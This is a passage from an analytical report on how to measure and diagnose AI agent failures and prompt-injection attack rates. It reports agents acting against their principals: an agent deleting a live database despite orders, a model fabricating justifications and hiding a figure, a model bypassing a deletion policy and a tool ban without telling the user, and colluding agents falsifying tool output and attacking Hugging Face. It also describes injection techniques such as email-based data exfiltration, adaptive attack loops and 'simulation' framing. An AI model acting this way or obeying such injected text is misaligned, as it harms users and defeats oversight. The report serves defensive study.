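Importance sampling is much harder for agents because a single run may contain thousands of tokens and dozens of tool calls. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. If each ratio is 1% too high, the weight of a 2,000-token run is too high by a factor of about 400 million (1.01^2,000). In practice the ratios vary in both directions, but a few runs can still have such large weights that they determine the whole estimate.

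*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed with agents in mind. The method gradually changes a copy of the model's weights to make the rare event more common, and limits the changes when the sampling weights become unstable. The training signal does not have to match the event exactly. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal can reward only the delete command, because the event cannot happen without it.

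For one group of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the computation used for training. But the events were properties of short texts by two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, rather than agents' actions. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights can be stable even if the copy never produces the failure in one of the ways it can happen. In that case, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples will not reveal the error.

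Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but did not test it. It multiplies the model's probability ratios over all turns and leaves out the user's messages because, after the same text, they are equally likely whichever version of the model wrote it. The same would be true of tool results. Testers would still need a realistic simulation of the user, or of tools such as a mailbox or a bank, because errors in the simulation would carry over into the estimate.

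A tester could instead estimate the risk of each step and combine the results, but steps are not independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the calculation needs the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Runs without an early error become rarer as tasks get longer, so there is less data about late steps. The paper also notes that few studies have directly measured the dependence between steps in deployed agents.

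Guarantees for multi-step agents so far exist on a small scale. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) tested two-step agents with a target of 90% coverage for the whole run. Eleven of twelve configurations met the target, and the other reached 89.4%. The recommended default is to divide the permitted 10% error equally among the steps, which allows 5% for each of two steps. With fifty steps, each would be allowed only 0.2%, and checking that limit would take far more data.

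### What can an agent's owner measure?

The shop owner's assistant probably runs on a closed model, so the owner can see its outputs but not its weights. This rules out several of the methods:

| Method | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecast of the highest risk among n queries | Token probabilities or repeated outputs |
| Angell and colleagues | Estimate of the risk of one query | Model weights |
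| Yang and colleagues | Estimate of the risk of one query | Model weights |
| Nazeri and colleagues | Certain lower limit for one query | Model internals |
| Davidov and colleagues | Number of outputs before the first unsafe one | Repeated outputs |

The model's developer has the weights and could use all five. An owner or an outside assessor would have to rely on the developer's results or on repeated runs.

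Repeated runs can take a lot of computation. Testing 1,000 emails 500 times each takes 500,000 runs, in a sandbox where the payments are not real. Even then, an email that causes a failure once in 10,000 runs would most likely cause none in 500. Its estimated probability would then be zero, which has no score on Jones and colleagues' scale. Fitting the line requires ten emails with a measurable risk, so a very reliable assistant may provide nothing to extrapolate from. A fully deterministic assistant has the same problem, because each email causes a failure either every time or never.

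*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that might reduce the compute needed. It samples from the original model but devotes more of the compute to half-written replies that seem informative about the rare event. An agent's tester could try something similar, without the weights, by saving the sandbox partway through a suspicious run and continuing from that point many times. The paper's method is for text generation, so its results do not show how well this would work with tools.

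Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use. The assistant's provider could rerun each week's riskiest emails in a sandbox and update the forecast. This could reveal a new kind of risky email before it caused a wrong payment, but it would come too late to stop an email designed to work the first time.

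## How does deliberate manipulation differ from honest error?

An honest error is a failure that nobody intended. In a manipulation, someone chooses an input to make the agent fail, and can usually try again with a different one. Both can lead an agent to make the same wrong payment, so the payment alone isn't enough to identify the cause. An agent can also mislead its user without an outside attacker.

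### Malicious and non-malicious faults

Computer engineers made a similar distinction long before LLM agents existed. Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separated faults, errors and failures. A failure is a departure from correct service, an error is a wrong internal state that can lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Suppose a forged email puts a wrong account number into the assistant's notes, and the assistant pays that account. The email is the fault, the wrong number is the error and the payment is the failure. (The everyday phrase "honest error" covers all three.)

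The taxonomy classifies faults from eight viewpoints, including objective and intent. A fault is malicious if a person introduced it to cause harm, and deliberate if it came from a decision rather than an oversight. For example, a shop owner who switches off an account check to get the bills paid before a holiday creates a deliberate but non-malicious fault.

For the owner of an agent, five differences matter most:

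| | Honest error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input? | Nobody chooses it for its effect on the agent | The attacker |
| What follows a failed attempt? | The next input is no more dangerous | The attacker can revise the input |
| Can one success spread? | Only if similar inputs happen to arise elsewhere | The attacker can send the same text to other agents |
| Is it concealed? | Only by accident | Often on purpose |
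| Who gains? | Nobody, or somebody by luck | The attacker |

These differences affect how well past results predict future ones. If next month's emails resemble this month's, the assistant will probably make honest errors at about the same rate. But an attacker can raise the failure rate at any time by revising an email until it works and then sending it to a thousand shops.

### A deleted database and a dozen eggs

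In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, the business of the investor Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the deletion happened during a code freeze, after Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). That statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but false explanation of its actions. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. The company then separated development databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

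Earlier that year, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen for about $31, although it should have asked for confirmation before buying anything.

Nobody had planted instructions for either agent. Whoever sold the eggs made some money, but only by luck.

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a manipulation of Microsoft's Copilot, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites. Instructions in an email could make this office assistant look up private information and hide it in a link as invisible characters. If the user clicked the link, the information went to the attacker. This was a demonstration rather than a theft, but it worked on a product that companies were using. Rehberger chose the input, designed the concealment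 and could have reused the email against other Copilot users.

Honest errors can also be systematic, so a repeated failure does not prove an attack. If an invoice shows one total before a discount and another after it, the assistant might pay the larger one every time. The supplier may have meant no harm when designing the invoice, but a supplier who notices the overpayments and keeps the layout has begun to exploit the error.

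### Attacks that leave no trace in the reply

Dziemian and colleagues organised a public competition in manipulating agents and published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The competition used 41 scenarios. In each one, an agent worked on an ordinary task, and the participant controlled a piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a comment in a code file or part of a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it.

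In one scenario close to the shop owner's situation, a user asks an assistant whether any emails are urgent. A fake marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Carrying out the action and concealing it were partly separate problems for an attacker. When Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out a harmful action, its reply also passed the concealment check about 53% of the time, compared with about 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. An owner who read every reply carefully might therefore have noticed many of the failures, but far from all. Most agents also keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for users to inspect in practice.

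The researchers then tested whether attacks transferred between models by trying 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models plus two others. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, transferred best. The 44 such attacks in the sample succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5.

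Attackers could also reuse a successful attack with very little rewriting. One participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation, and these worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Honest errors involve no one who can find a weakness once and then exploit it in other tasks and other companies' models.

The transfer results may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt a successful attack for other models before submitting it. The set-up also favoured attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers had asked providers to turn off extra safeguards such as filters. But each attack had only one turn, and the attacker could not respond to what the agent did next.

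### When does a false statement count as deception?

After deleting the database, Replit's agent told Lemkin that it could not be restored, but Lemkin then recovered the data. According to Fortune, Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Based on this difference, a false statement can be provisionally defined as a mistake if the model lacked the right answer, and as deception if it had the right answer but gave a different one.

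This definition requires evidence of what information the model had, usually from its private reasoning (the text it writes before its reply). The model need not have a motive. It might write a confident explanation simply because training rewarded answers that look well supported.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes this kind of evidence. Anthropic used automated tools to summarise about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. The clearest worrying pattern was a confident final answer that the reasoning did not support. In one puzzle about folding a cube, the model's reasoning shows that it guessed picture B because the puzzle looked familiar. Its reply then justified B by describing how the diagonals met at the edges, an analysis it had never carried out.

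If B was wrong, choosing it was a mistake, because the model did not have the right answer. The claim about the analysis is different, because the reply contradicted the model's own reasoning, which accurately described how it had arrived at B.

Another case was more clearly deliberate. In an accounting question, Opus 5 calculated 3,300, which was not among the options. It guessed that the expected answer was 3,600 and presented that as the result of its calculation. Its reasoning shows that it omitted one figure from its reply because it would have revealed the inconsistency. Anthropic found misleading answers at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored during internal use.

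Separate benchmarks measure mistakes and deception. AA-Omniscience tests whether a model can answer factual questions without web access. Opus 5 answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also hallucinated slightly more answers. MASK records what a model says it believes, then tests whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. On MASK, Opus 5 was slightly less honest than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but more honest than the other models in the comparison.

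Private reasoning can be incomplete, so Anthropic also examined the model's internal activations, using a tool that translates them into short descriptions. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 noticed that it would count the same receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would mention the overlap, but the final report included the inflated total without comment. The decoded activations from that point contained the thought that a grader "likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader.

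In another task, a policy blocked Opus 5 from deleting rows in a live database, and it used a workaround to delete them anyway. The decoded activations suggested that the model believed the user had approved this, though the user had not. If the decoding is right, the model was mistaken about the approval rather than lying about it, but the workaround still broke the policy.

These examples show what can happen but not how often, because Anthropic ran this analysis mostly on an early version of the model and on transcripts its monitoring had already flagged. A model wrote the descriptions, and they could be wrong.

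### Agents that falsified their own records

A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, studied about 1,300 transcripts with help from the non-profit Redwood Research.

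Around 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way, so they searched for ways to make the transcripts look legitimate. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool output. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but it returned "SPOOFTEST" at once.

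The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, and it classified 97 as interested in the scorer or its code. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The few agents that considered alerting a human did not do so.

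This incident has all the marks of manipulation except an outside attacker. The agents chose inputs for their effect on the scorer, revised techniques that failed, passed successful ones to other agents and tried to hide what they had done. They stood to gain a passing score. The 2004 taxonomy does not quite cover this case because it applies "malicious" only to faults that people introduce.

The incident also combined deception with a simple mistake. The agents feared a check that OpenAI had not set up, so they could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

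METR found very little reasoning about deceiving humans. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, gives a typical example of the worst cases, in which an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. But the evidence has gaps, partly because AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable" did most of the reading. All the falsified output that METR found also came from small, obvious tests, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

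### Consistent and incoherent failures

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They divided a model's error into two parts:

**error = bias² + variance**

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

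In the version based on squared errors, a pass/fail task with success probability s has an error of 1 − s, a bias² of (1 − s)² and a variance of s(1 − s). The earlier agents A and B both succeed 80% of the time, but agent A always fails the same tasks, so its error-incoherence is 0. Agent B can fail any task, so its error is 0.2, its variance is 0.16 and its error-incoherence is 80%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but when the researchers split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half, the longer runs were also more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3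 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the result for the hardest questions was noisy.

The paper concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The OpenAI incident is a reason for caution about this forecast because it shows that many long runs can fail in the same direction. It involved newer models on very long tasks, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined the same attack. However, these agents were influencing each other, whereas Hägele and colleagues studied separate runs, and one incident does not overturn their measurements.

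Error-incoherence also doesn't measure whether anybody caused the failure on purpose. If the assistant always misreads an honest invoice, the error is all bias. If a planted email works once in a hundred runs, s is 0.99 and 99% of the error is variance, even though an attacker caused every wrong payment.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave better in the test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises. Suppose its failure rate is f₁ when it recognises a test and f₂ otherwise, including in real use. Testers would then measure:

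**measured failure rate = r · f₁ + (1 − r) · f₂**

If the model recognises 90% of tests, never fails those and fails 1% of everything else, the testers measure a failure rate of 0.1% when the real rate is 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise, because the tests don't represent real use.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 5 could tell real sessions from artificial copies, and Anthropic's system card includes the findings. When given one of each and asked to tell them apart, the model was right 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing. Without being asked, however, it raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 9.8% of runs of the same evaluation.

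The 95% figure measures what the model can do when asked. The model may not consider the question otherwise, so the figure is not a value for r. But a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. The institute says there is some evidence that models can act on such awareness without expressing it. Opus 5 did not compromise safety research in any of the runs where nothing prompted it to, but because of this evidence the institute was not confident that good results in its evaluation would carry over to real use.

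In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than earlier models did, and Anthropic does not know why. The model may have suspected tests less often, or it may have suspected them just as often and written about it less.

Conversely, models can mistake real work for a test. During internal use, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a command-line tool its instructions prohibited, and did not tell the user. Its decoded activations referred to how a grader might see this, although the session was not part of training.

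### Diagnosing one wrong payment

Suppose the assistant sends $1,840 to an account that is not on the shop owner's list of suppliers. An email had arrived that morning, apparently from a regular supplier, announcing new bank details and telling the assistant to use them immediately. An investigator can work through four steps.

The investigator restores the mailbox in a sandbox and repeats the request 20 times. The assistant makes the wrong payment in 14 of the runs, so it was not a one-off slip. If all 20 runs had been correct, the investigator still could not have ruled out the email, because an attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing all 20 times. In the 2026 competition, many successful attacks did not work again when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

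The investigator deletes the suspect email and runs the request another 20 times, with no wrong payments. If the email made no difference, the chance of all 14 failures falling in the first 20 runs would be about two in a million. The email therefore almost certainly caused the payment.

An email that causes an assistant to pay the wrong account is not necessarily an attack, because a supplier's clerk could have mistyped the account number. To check, the investigator reruns the assistant with the same email and bank details but removes the instruction addressed to the assistant. If the wrong payments continue, the assistant acts on any email that names an account, and an innocent typo could have the same effect. If they stop, the assistant was following the instruction, which is stronger evidence of manipulation, although a genuine supplier might also write "please use these details immediately".

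To find out who gains, the owner calls the supplier on a number from an old invoice. If the supplier sent the email and one digit of the account number is wrong, this was probably an honest error. If the supplier knows nothing about the email and the account belongs to whoever sent it, it was fraud. The assistant's provider could also check whether other shops received the same message, since attackers often reuse what works.

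An investigator can look for deception by comparing the assistant's reasoning with its report. If the reasoning accepts the new details as genuine and the report mentions them openly, the email deceived the assistant, which passed on its mistake honestly. But if the reasoning notes that the account is not on the list and the report says that all payments went to listed suppliers, the assistant deceived the owner. The assistant could do this whether the email was forged or genuine, so the investigator may find both an attack and deception by the assistant.

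The last step is the hardest for an owner to do alone. Dziemian and colleagues point out that leading AI companies do not usually show users the raw reasoning, so the owner may need the provider's help. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. The investigator should also compare the assistant's log with the bank's statement, because OpenAI's agents falsified tool output in their transcripts.

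## What happens to a measured attack rate when the attacker adapts?

A measured attack rate usually rises when the attacker adapts, sometimes from almost zero to almost 100%. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes an example. An automated attacker tried to hijack a coding agent based on the older Claude Opus 5 in 40 scenarios, and 2.68% of its attempts succeeded. A stronger version of the attacker succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts in the same scenarios.

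In a static test, the testers choose the attacks in advance, often reusing ones that worked on older models. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defended agent responds and revises the attack. Both kinds of test can underestimate the worst-case failure rate, because any test tries only some of the inputs an attacker can produce. Even if every attack fails, the agent may still have a weakness that this attacker did not find.

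### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. An attacker who wanted money from the shop owner could set up a private copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox and then:

1. write several versions of an email that asks for a payment;
2. run the assistant on each version and score how close it came to paying;
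3. keep the versions that scored best;
4. use them to write the next batch.

A static attacker would send the first version and stop.

The researchers ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to work out which changes to the text should make the attack more effective. They are unreliable on language models because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks and rewards it for the ones that work. Search methods have a language model rewrite the best attacks found so far. For the fourth method, the researchers held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

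Only the gradient methods need access to the model's internals. The others can work from the agent's visible behaviour, so keeping the weights secret does not stop them.

Adaptive tests take a lot of computation, which helps explain why developers of defences often skip them. GCG, a widely used gradient method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise about 20 tokens. Developers often run a method like this with little computation and without adapting it to their own defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this little better than reusing a fixed list of old attacks.

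### Twelve defences that had looked safe

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

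Two of the defences try to keep an agent focused on its user's request. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the request after the untrusted text. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The benchmark's own static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the search method succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Competition participants also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

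One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent is already trying to fulfil that request.

The study's attack rates are not comparable across defences, because the researchers used a different benchmark for each group and chose whichever attack they expected to work best. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how much effort that would take. A defence that forces an attacker to spend a week instead of an hour may still be worth having, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a day on a GPU cluster is enough to defeat it.

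Image classifier researchers had learned the same lesson years earlier, when simple attacks repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences. Algorithms that use little compute attack image classifiers better than people can, but people are still often better at attacking language models. A convincing test of an agent therefore also needs human attackers, which makes it slower and more expensive.

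### Smaller gaps between static and adaptive tests

Some comparisons show a smaller increase than the jump from 1% to 95%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on AgentDojo and recorded the most successful static and adaptive attack on each. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one. The average increase across the two models was 15.8 points.

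Even these increases may overstate the effect of adaptation, because some of the difference could come from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of computation, so the researchers ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, while the static rates come from 420 cases. The increases could also be too small, because a limited search may miss much stronger attacks.

He and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap. Most of the defences they tested check whether text looks or behaves like a known attack, and an attacker can keep rewording the text until it doesn't. The attacker cannot change the user's request, so a check based on that request is harder to evade. The researchers therefore trained a model to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the request. Six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on one base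 model and 3.75% on the other. If each attack ran on 40 cases, these rates correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 tries.

This is promising, but the field's history is a reason for caution. The researchers tested their own defence, and nobody knows how well it would work against a team that set out to break it. An agent can also cause harm while obeying the user's request. If the shop owner asks the assistant to pay this week's invoices, paying a forged invoice follows from that request.

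In tests published in January 2025, NIST found a larger gap for an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack it tested succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest one that testers developed for this agent succeeded 81% of the time.

### One model, many attack rates

A developer can report very different rates for the same model depending on the kind of work, the number of attempts and the safeguards. These are the results for Opus 5 from the system card that Anthropic published in July 2026:

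| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, no safeguards | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, strongest safeguards | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the computer-use test, the agent operates a desktop through its graphical interface. Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan, carried out the attacks in both this test and the coding test.

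The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (0.56%), and those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%). A reader who saw only the attempt-level rate would think the agent much safer than a reader who saw only the scenario-level rate.

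The coding and computer-use tests have almost the same attempt-level rate but very different scenario-level rates. All of the roughly 15 successful attacks in the computer-use test came from one of its 14 scenarios. The average rate therefore overstates the risk for owners whose work resembles the other 13 scenarios and understates it for owners whose work resembles the one that was broken.

Testers can also make a scenario-level rate look better or worse by changing the number of attempts. The browser test allowed only ten attempts per scenario, so its 11 broken scenarios out of 129 can't be compared directly with the 13 out of 40 broken after 200 attempts.

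### Rankings that change with the test

The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark consists of attacks that people wrote during its public competitions and that worked on several models. In the July results, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.6% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. But in the browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and only 0.93% against Sonnet 5. The attacks succeeded in 71 of the 129 scenarios for Mythos 5 and nine for Sonnet 5.

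Test results also differ for a more recent model, the small Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but was less resistant than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on the fixed Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test in Opus 5.5's system card.

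The fixed benchmark is still useful for comparing developers because every model faces the same attacks. In the September version, which has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In July, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

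The comparison is somewhat uneven. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while other developers' public services may have had such safeguards switched on. Competitions also tend to produce attacks that work better against the models taking part, so Anthropic now leaves those models out of its comparison.

A fixed benchmark also goes out of date unless somebody adds new attacks. The September version had nine more scenarios than the July one. Anthropic had also begun requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests, which sent some requests to an older model. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, but these changes make it impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the new attacks.

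### A stronger attacker on the same 40 scenarios

The two coding tests in the September system card offer a cleaner comparison, because only the attacker changed between them, not the scenarios or the number of attempts. Gray Swan had trained the second version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The table also shows the effect of probes, which check tool call results for injected instructions before the model acts on those results.

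| Model | Original attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios broken by the stronger attacker despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 was much more resistant than Fable 5 to the original attacker but slightly less resistant to the stronger one. For Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by four-fifths but protected no scenario from an attacker with 200 attempts.

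Even the original attacker's 2.68% is almost five times the 0.56% from July. The main reason is probably a safeguard meant to keep the newer models from helping with hacking. When a classifier flags a request, the safeguard can redirect it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. The July test of Opus 5 did not include this fallback, but in September Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests. Sonnet 5 never fell back to Opus 4.8, and its rate hardly changed between the two reports.

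Fallback explains even more of the results for Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and every successful attack was among them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. This doesn't prove that it would have resisted the attacks that the classifier sent to Opus 4.8, which may have been more dangerous. Whether it would have makes little difference to the user, because the agent includes both models and the classifier that chooses between them.

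On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the fallback did not measurably raise the attack success rate. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.06% of the runs that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 0.07% of the others. Testers who used only this benchmark would have concluded that the fallback was safe.

Claude Fable 5.2 still passes blocked hacking-related requests to Opus 4.8. In early testing, its classifiers blocked about 60% fewer such requests than Fable 5.1's did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fallback should therefore be rarer in ordinary use, but the effect on attack rates depends on how often requests with planted instructions still trigger the classifiers.

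### Ten attempts, a hundred attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent 4.7% chance, the results would have been:

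**ten attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 38%**

**a hundred attempts: 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99%**

The measured rates are lower, especially at a hundred attempts, probably because some scenarios are much more vulnerable than others. Further attempts on an easy scenario mostly repeat an earlier success, and further attempts on a very hard one fail.

A simple model shows how well this fits. Suppose 63% of the scenarios are vulnerable, each attempt on them succeeds with probability 7.5%, and the other 37% never fail. The average for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. For k attempts, the average is:

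**0.63 × [1 − (1 − 0.075)^k]**

| Attempts | Measured | If all scenarios were equally risky | If 63% were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Many other mixtures would fit three data points about as well, and the real scenarios probably cover a range of risks instead of falling into two groups. Attempts that closely resemble each other would also flatten the curve, even if the scenarios were equally risky. But if attempts are independent, differences in risk between scenarios can't make the curve rise faster than the equal-risk prediction. Because (1 − s)^k is a convex function of the success probability s, variation between scenarios raises the average chance that all k attempts fail.

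An owner cannot tell from the 4.7% average whether their agent's set-up is vulnerable or resistant. In the simple model, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once against a vulnerable set-up and no chance against a resistant one.

Other tests show the same flattening. When NIST repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have reached practically 100% if all attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed. VentureBeat reported that in computer-use tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so three scenarios probably account for the whole difference.

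The flattening may also reflect the attacker's limits. A scenario that withstands 200 attempts by one attacker may fail on the first attempt by a better one. The original version of Shade broke 27 of the 40 coding scenarios for Opus 5, and the other 13 might have looked safe. The stronger version broke all 40.

### What zero out of 129 supports

No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test with the strongest safeguards. The Decoder reported this result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic calls these safeguards auto mode, and they combine the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

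All ten attempts failed in each of the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, the 95% upper limit on the share of that set in which these attacks would succeed within ten attempts would be 3/129, or about 2.3%. Dividing 3 by the total of 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%, but this wrongly treats the ten attempts in each scenario as independent tests.

The zero is weaker evidence about auto mode itself. Without safeguards, Opus 5 resisted every attack in 118 of the 129 scenarios, so auto mode probably had something to stop in only about 11. Stopping the attacks in all 11 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 24% in such scenarios. The Mythos 5 results are more informative because attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4%. Auto mode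 is clearly effective against this set of attacks.

The result does not extend to attacks designed to get past auto mode. In the September version of the browser test, the testers developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the newer models, which makes it closer to a static test. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 again had no failures with auto mode in 110 scenarios, but one attack succeeded against Fable 5 after it had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found they were all in low-severity scenarios.

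Shade is only partly adaptive too. Gray Swan trained the original version against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the latest ones. An attacker who trained directly against the latest model would presumably do better. Earlier system cards included a bug bounty in which people attacked the newest model live, but in July the bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up.

### Are these attackers too powerful?

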